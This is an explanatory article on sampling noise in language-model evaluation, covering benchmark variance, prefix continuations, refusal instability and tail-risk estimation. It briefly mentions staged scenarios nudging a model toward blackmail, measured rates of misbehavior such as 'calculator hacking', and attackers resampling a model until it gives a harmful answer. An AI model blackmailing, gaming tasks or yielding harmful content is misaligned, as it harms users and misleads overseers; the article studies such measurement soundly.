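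When $K=1$ and answers are either right or wrong, the two parts of the variance add up to $p(1-p)$, where $p$ is the average accuracy. This is 0.24 for both models above, so each score has a standard error of 4.9 percentage points on 100 questions. Ten runs per question reduce the second model's standard error to 1.5 points, because all of its variance comes from differences between runs. The first model's standard error stays at 4.9 points, since all of its variance comes from the choice of questions.

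Miller works through the case where $q$ is spread evenly between 0 and 1. The variance between questions is 1/12 and the variance between runs is 1/6. Averaging two runs per question removes a third of the total variance and averaging four removes half, but no number of runs can remove more than two thirds.

Miller advises against lowering the temperature to reduce the noise, even though it seems to take less compute than repeated sampling. In a true-or-false test with $q$ spread evenly between 0 and 1, greedy decoding makes the model always right or always wrong on each question. This removes the variance between runs but triples the variance between questions from 1/12 to 1/4. The total variance for a single run is 1/4 either way, but with greedy decoding, repeated runs can no longer reduce it. Greedy decoding can also change the average accuracy, which goes from 67% with sampling to 75%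 if $q$ is spread evenly between 1/3 and 1.

When a model answers a question in one token, without reasoning first, an evaluator can avoid sampling noise by reading $q$ from the next-token distribution. If the model writes a chain of thought first, the evaluator has to sample.

### How much repetition buys

In *How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?*, Zhou, Wen and colleagues (2026) measured both parts on a real benchmark. They gave 16 models 99 recent problems from LeetCode, a website that automatically tests submitted programs. Each model attempted each problem five times with each of two prompts, for 15,840 attempts in total.

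On average, a model passed all five attempts or failed all five on 80% of the problems, so averaging over repeated runs removes little noise. For the median model, even unlimited runs could narrow the confidence interval by at most 14%. The limit was 23% for the model whose results varied most between runs. It would be 42% if pass rates were spread evenly between 0 and 1 across problems, as in Miller's example.

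Repeated runs can make a score look more precise than it is. If an analyst treats a model's 495 attempts under one prompt, five at each of 99 problems, as independent, the resulting interval is about half as wide as it should be for predicting accuracy on new problems, because the five attempts at each problem provide mostly the same evidence. The same interval is about twice as wide as it should be for accuracy on these 99 problems, because differences in difficulty are then not a source of error. Related questions can also make a score look too precise. The MGSM benchmark has 250 math problems in several languages, for a total of 2,500 questions. For Anthropic's models, Miller found a standard error of 1.62 points when treating translations of the same problem as related and 0.86 when ignoring that relationship.

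With correct intervals, 12 of the 15 pairs of neighbors on the programming leaderboard were too close to separate. More problems would help most, but reliable new problems are expensive. If a problem costs $c_p$ to create and an attempt costs $c_g$, the number of runs that gives the most precision for the money is

$$R^*=\sqrt{\frac{\mathbb{E}[q(1-q)]}{\mathrm{Var}(q)}\cdot\frac{c_p}{c_g}}$$

On this benchmark, five runs are best if a problem costs roughly 80 times as much as an attempt. An evaluator needs at least two runs to measure how much each of the two kinds of variation contributes.

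The 14% is specific to this benchmark at a temperature of 0.3. Repetition would help more at higher temperatures or with more problems of medium difficulty.

### Comparing two models

Repeating the runs often helps more when two models answer the same questions. If both models had exactly the same $q$ on every question, subtracting one score from the other would cancel the differences in difficulty, and all the remaining noise would come from the runs. Real models only roughly agree on which questions are hard, so some question noise remains.

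Across a very large number of model pairs, Wang found that the noise from runs was usually larger than the noise from questions at temperatures between 0.7 and 1. On HumanEval, a set of 164 programming tasks, two models with accuracies near 50% must differ by 11 points to be statistically distinguishable if one ignores that they answered the same questions. Comparing them question by question lowers this threshold to 8 points, and averaging many runs as well lowers it to between 2 and 4.

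Wang's results don't contradict the 14% limit, which applies to one model's score, not to the difference between two scores. Temperature can change which source of noise is larger. On CRUXEval, a test of reasoning about code, it was question noise at a temperature of 0.2 and run noise at 0.8. Even with question-by-question comparisons and five runs, most neighboring models on the programming leaderboard could not be told apart. Because the leaderboard used a low temperature, the remaining noise probably came mainly from differences in which problems were hard for each model.

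Developers often report only how much scores vary between runs. *Jais 3* does more than most papers by running each benchmark three times, changing only the seed. Nearly 90% of its results vary by less than one point between runs, and the largest standard deviation, 4.2 points, is on a benchmark with 100 questions. These figures don't include the uncertainty that comes from the choice of questions. One of the models scored 78.8% on a test of Arab culture with about 180 questions. Its standard deviation between runs was 0.6 points, but the standard error for new questions of the same kind is about 3 points.

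This affects small benchmarks most. Yauney, Warraich and Swayamdipta (2025), in *How Reliable Is Language Model Micro-Benchmarking?*, tested methods that replace a large benchmark with a few well-chosen questions. With ten questions, no method could correctly rank two models at least 80% of the time when their scores on the full MMLU-Pro benchmark were 3.5 points apart. Ranking similar models consistently often took as many as 250 questions, and at that size a random selection did about as well as a carefully chosen one.

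### Continuations that share a prefix

A question and a half-written text are both prefixes, so what holds for repeated answers to a question also holds for repeated continuations of the text. In the story about the hotel and the spaceship, the chance of a happy ending was 0.65 at the start and 0.8 once the model had written "hotel". A hundred continuations sampled after "hotel" give a good estimate of the 0.8 but almost no information about the 0.65, because they all share the same first sampled word.

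Let an evaluator sample $m$ prefixes of length $t$ and continue each one $K$ times. The variance of the average is

$$\frac{1}{m}\left(\mathrm{Var}(q_t)+\frac{\mathbb{E}[q_t(1-q_t)]}{K}\right)$$

This is the formula for benchmark scores with prefixes in place of questions. Increasing $K$ shrinks only the variance remaining after the prefix. For the story, the first draw contributes 0.0525 to the variance and the rest contributes 0.175, which gives the following errors for a hundred endings.

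| How the evaluator gets 100 endings | Standard error | Separate stories that would be as informative |
|---|---|---|
| 100 separate stories | 0.048 | 100 |
| 10 first draws, 10 continuations of each | 0.084 | 33 |
| 1 first draw, 100 continuations | 0.233 | 4 |

Continuations become less useful as the prefix determines more of the outcome. A thousand continuations that branch near the end of the text, where $q_t$ is almost 0 or 1, are barely better than one finished text.

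None of this is a flaw if the evaluator wants to know about that particular prefix, as in a search for forking points. But the result does not establish how the model behaves in general.

### Prefixes the model did not write

Evaluators often start from prefixes the model didn't write, such as a staged conversation or another model's half-finished work. Each prefix still has a well-defined eventual probability, but an average over them may misrepresent the model's own behavior because it weights prefixes by how often the other writer produces them.

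Suppose another writer chooses "spaceship" 90% of the time. If the model finishes that writer's stories, 35% end happily (0.1 × 0.8 + 0.9 × 0.3), compared with 65% of the stories it writes entirely itself. Both conditional probabilities are exact, and only the mix of prefixes is different.

If the evaluator knows how likely each writer is to produce each prefix, reweighting can correct the average. The model writes "hotel" seven times as often as the other writer and "spaceship" a third as often. Weighting the prefixes by these ratios gives an average of 0.1 × 7 × 0.8 + 0.9 × ⅓ × 0.3 = 0.65. For long prefixes, the correction usually becomes unreliable. A difference of 5% per token, always in the same direction, compounds to a factor of about 40 billion after 500 tokens, so one or two prefixes can get nearly all the weight. Reweighting also can't supply prefixes that the other writer never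 produces.

An evaluator can also put a model in a situation it would hardly ever reach on its own. For example, a staged scenario may give the model a chain of thought that already favors blackmail. The model's subsequent behavior may matter if real users or attackers can create the same situation, but it isn't evidence of how often the model would reach it unaided. The model may also ignore or overwrite inserted text that doesn't fit, as in the insertion experiments by Macar and colleagues.

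OpenAI has measured fairly directly how much sampling randomness matters in ordinary conversations. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) took real ChatGPT conversations with an older model, cut each one off after a user message, and had an unreleased model write the next reply. They counted 20 kinds of misbehavior in these replies and compared the rates with those after release.

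The predicted rates were mostly within a factor of two to five of the real ones. The largest error for GPT-5.4 was for a misbehavior the researchers call calculator hacking, which was predicted to occur in 1.7 of every 100,000 replies but occurred in 35.2. To find the cause of such errors, they also had GPT-5.4 continue conversations from its own deployment in the same simulated environment, so any difference between the two simulations must come from the older model's prefixes. Those prefixes accounted for little of the error. With a perfect simulation of the environment, including the tools the model can use, the largest error would have been about 2.5-fold.

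This is reassuring, but the case was favorable because the older model was closely related to the new one, and the new one wrote only a single reply. Errors could grow over a long task where each step builds on the last. Overall, the method was not clearly better than assuming that every rate would stay the same as for the previous model, though it was better for 8 of the 11 kinds of misbehavior whose rates changed by at least half.

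### How often refusals change

Safety tests commonly send each harmful request once and record whether the model refuses. *The Instability of Safety* (Larsen, 2025) tested four open models with 7 to 12 billion parameters on 876 such requests, using five seeds at each of four temperatures. Another model labeled each response as a refusal, partial compliance or full compliance.

Depending on the model, 18% to 28% of the requests got more than one label across the 20 responses. Part of that variation comes from mixing temperatures. At a temperature of 1.0 alone, with five responses per request, 13% to 24% of the requests got more than one label. Even under greedy decoding, 5% to 12% did, because of rounding noise and inconsistent labeling.

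These percentages depend on the number of tries. If a model departs from its usual response to a request 5% of the time, a set of five responses will include at least one departure 23% of the time, and a set of twenty will include one 64% of the time. The rate at which a single response agrees with the most common label is a more stable measure. For Llama 3.1 8B, this rate was 98.7% under greedy decoding and 90.3% at a temperature of 1.0.

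So one response per request usually shows what the model typically does, and over hundreds of requests many of the errors cancel out. But one response is weak evidence that a model is safe on a particular request. The instability was also concentrated in certain subjects. Responses were clearly inconsistent for nearly 90% of requests for copyrighted text, but for none of the 15 requests about self-harm. The labels add some uncertainty too, since switching to a different labeling model raised the share of requests on which Llama's responses varied from 27% to 32%.

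Tests of character have the same weakness. A hostile reply proves that the model can produce one with that prompt, but the model may be able to do so even if the sampled reply is friendly. To describe a model as hostile or friendly, an evaluator needs to measure how often it gives each kind of reply, using a range of prompts and repeated samples.

### Behaviors that a test is likely to miss

A behavior with a 1% rate will be absent from 100 independent samples 37% of the time, since $0.99^{100}=0.37$. It takes about 300 samples to have a 95% chance of seeing it at least once. If $n$ samples contain no cases, the true rate could still be as high as about $3/n$. Williams and colleagues set out to detect new misbehavior at rates down to about 0.003%, which by this rule takes around 100,000 conversations.

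How a test divides its samples among prompts matters as much as the number of samples. If a behavior appears in 1% of responses, every prompt may trigger it 1% of the time, or 1% of prompts may always trigger it. A test with one response to each of 100 random prompts misses the behavior 37% of the time in both cases. A test with 100 responses to one random prompt also misses it 37% of the time in the first case, but 99% of the time in the second.

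The first kind of rarity occurs in models trained to be safe. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) sent 313 plainly harmful requests to five open models, without trying to get around their training.

| Model | Requests with a harmful response, one greedy try | Requests with at least one harmful response in 10,000 samples |
|---|---|---|
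| Llama-3.2-1B | 16.6% | 99.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.6% | 63.9% |
| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
| Olmo-3-7B | 0.3% | 17.9% |

The last column is pass@10,000 with harm counted as success. This figure is appropriate for an attacker who can ask repeatedly and recognize a useful answer, but misleading for a person who asks once. It is also very sensitive to the judge's mistakes. If the judge wrongly flagged one harmless response in 10,000, 63% of requests would seem to produce harm even if none did. The much lower figure for Olmo suggests that the judge was more accurate than that, at least on Olmo's responses.

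Drawing 10,000 samples for every request takes a lot of compute. Angell and colleagues reduce the number with *importance sampling*, which uses the same reweighting as the corrected story. They sample from an altered version of the model that produces the behavior more often, then weight each response by the original model's probability of writing it divided by the altered model's. Suppose a behavior has a probability of 0.001 in the original and 0.1 in the altered version, and each case gets a weight of 0.01. Then 500 samples contain about 50 cases, enough to estimate the rate to within about 13%. If the 500 samples came from the original model, there would be a 61% chance that none contained the behavior.

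In practice the weights are uneven, and the estimate can be far too low if the altered model rarely produces the kind of harmful response that the original would. In tests by Angell and colleagues, the estimates agreed with brute-force sampling but needed 10 to 20 times fewer samples, and 500 samples were enough to estimate rates near 1 in 10,000. The method also worked for sycophancy and hallucination. It requires exact token probabilities, so outsiders can't apply it to most commercial models. Harmless rewording of a request could also change its rate by several orders of magnitude, so a precise rate for one wording may be a poor guide to the rate for another.

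Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, study rarity among prompts instead. They use greedy decoding, so each prompt has one fixed response, and they look for prompts that produce extremely long or repetitive output. Their method finds the worst tenth of a random set of prompts, generates variations of those, finds the worst tenth again, and repeats until it reaches the target. If this takes three stages, the probability that a random prompt reaches the target is 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1, or 0.001. As few as 200 evaluations were enough, and the method needs only the model's responses, so it also worked on GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6.

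The resulting probability applies to the prompts that the procedure generates, which are strings of tokens chosen by a formula, not messages people would write. Eshra and colleagues caution against reading the results as rates in real use. The results are better suited to comparing models on the same artificial prompts.

### Evaluating the path to an answer

All of these methods judge a text by how it ends. *Answer-Distribution Trajectories* (Gonzàlez I Català, Bibiane-Schönlieb and colleagues, 2026) proposes also evaluating how the likely answers change as the model writes. For each question, the model wrote one chain of thought. Every 16 tokens, the researchers generated 16 continuations and counted how often each final answer appeared. They tested 16 open models on four benchmarks, three of mathematics and one of science questions.

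The result is a sequence of distributions over answers, which contains more information than their entropies. For example, the entropy can stay the same when the model moves from a 90% chance of answering 12 to a 90% chance of answering 18.

They then sort the texts by when the correct answer was the most common one among the continuations, including ties.

| Kind | Final answer | When the correct answer led |
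|---|---|---|
| Stable success | Right | Throughout |
| Detour success | Right | At the start and end, but not always in between |
| Rescue | Right | At the end but not at the start |
| Fragile success | Right | Not at the end |
| Never discovered | Wrong | Never |
| Escape | Wrong | At the start but not at the end |
| Failed rescue | Wrong | Only in between |
| Stochastic miss | Wrong | At the end |

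A fragile success is a correct answer that the model sampled even though, at the end of its reasoning, some wrong answer was more likely. A stochastic miss is a wrong answer that the model sampled even though the correct one was more likely. An ordinary benchmark counts the first as a success and the second as a failure, although the model was closer to solving the problem in the second case.

Models with similar accuracy had noticeably different mixtures of these kinds. On every measure of the path, such as how often the leading answer changed, texts by the same model on the same benchmark differed more than the averages for different models did, so one chain of thought is a poor guide to how a model usually reaches its answers. In the most accurate combinations of model and benchmark, the paths tended to involve fewer answers, change lead less often and settle earlier.

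Sampling noise can put a text in the wrong category. Suppose the model has a constant 70% chance of giving the correct answer and a 30% chance of giving one wrong answer throughout a chain of 240 tokens. With 16 continuations at each of the 16 checkpoints, the wrong answer will appear to lead at least once in about a third of such texts. Those texts can't be classed as "stable success", even though the model's probabilities never changed. Sampling noise also inflates the measures of how much the distribution moves, as the resampling experiments with larger samples showed.

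Real changes are also hard to interpret. Gonzàlez I Català and colleagues suggest that escapes and failed rescues can be signs of overthinking, where further reasoning leads the model away from the right answer. But if the eventual probability starts at 0.7, it has to fall at some point in the 30% of texts that end wrong, even if all the reasoning was useful. Likewise, a model that starts with a 30% chance of being right will succeed in 30% of texts, and these successes will look like rescues even if the model has no special ability to recover. To show that further reasoning did harm, a researcher has to compare the final answers with the stop-now answers.

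Path-based evaluation also takes a lot of compute, because it repeats the resampling all along the text. Evaluating a chain of 240 tokens takes 256 continuations, or about 31,000 tokens. The same number of tokens could instead generate 128 complete new solutions, enough to estimate the model's chance of solving the problem with a standard error of at most 4.4 percentage points. Evaluating one chain of 10,000 tokens, a length that is not unusual for current reasoning models, takes about 50 million tokens.

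New questions and fresh solutions are therefore a much better use of money for ranking models. Fresh solutions also reveal lucky successes, because a model that got a problem right by chance will usually fail when it tries again. Following the path can show where chance affected the outcome of a particular text. That is worth paying for when the text matters in its own right, such as a record of an agent doing something harmful. Gonzàlez I Català and colleagues leave open whether the extra information improves error prediction or training in practice.
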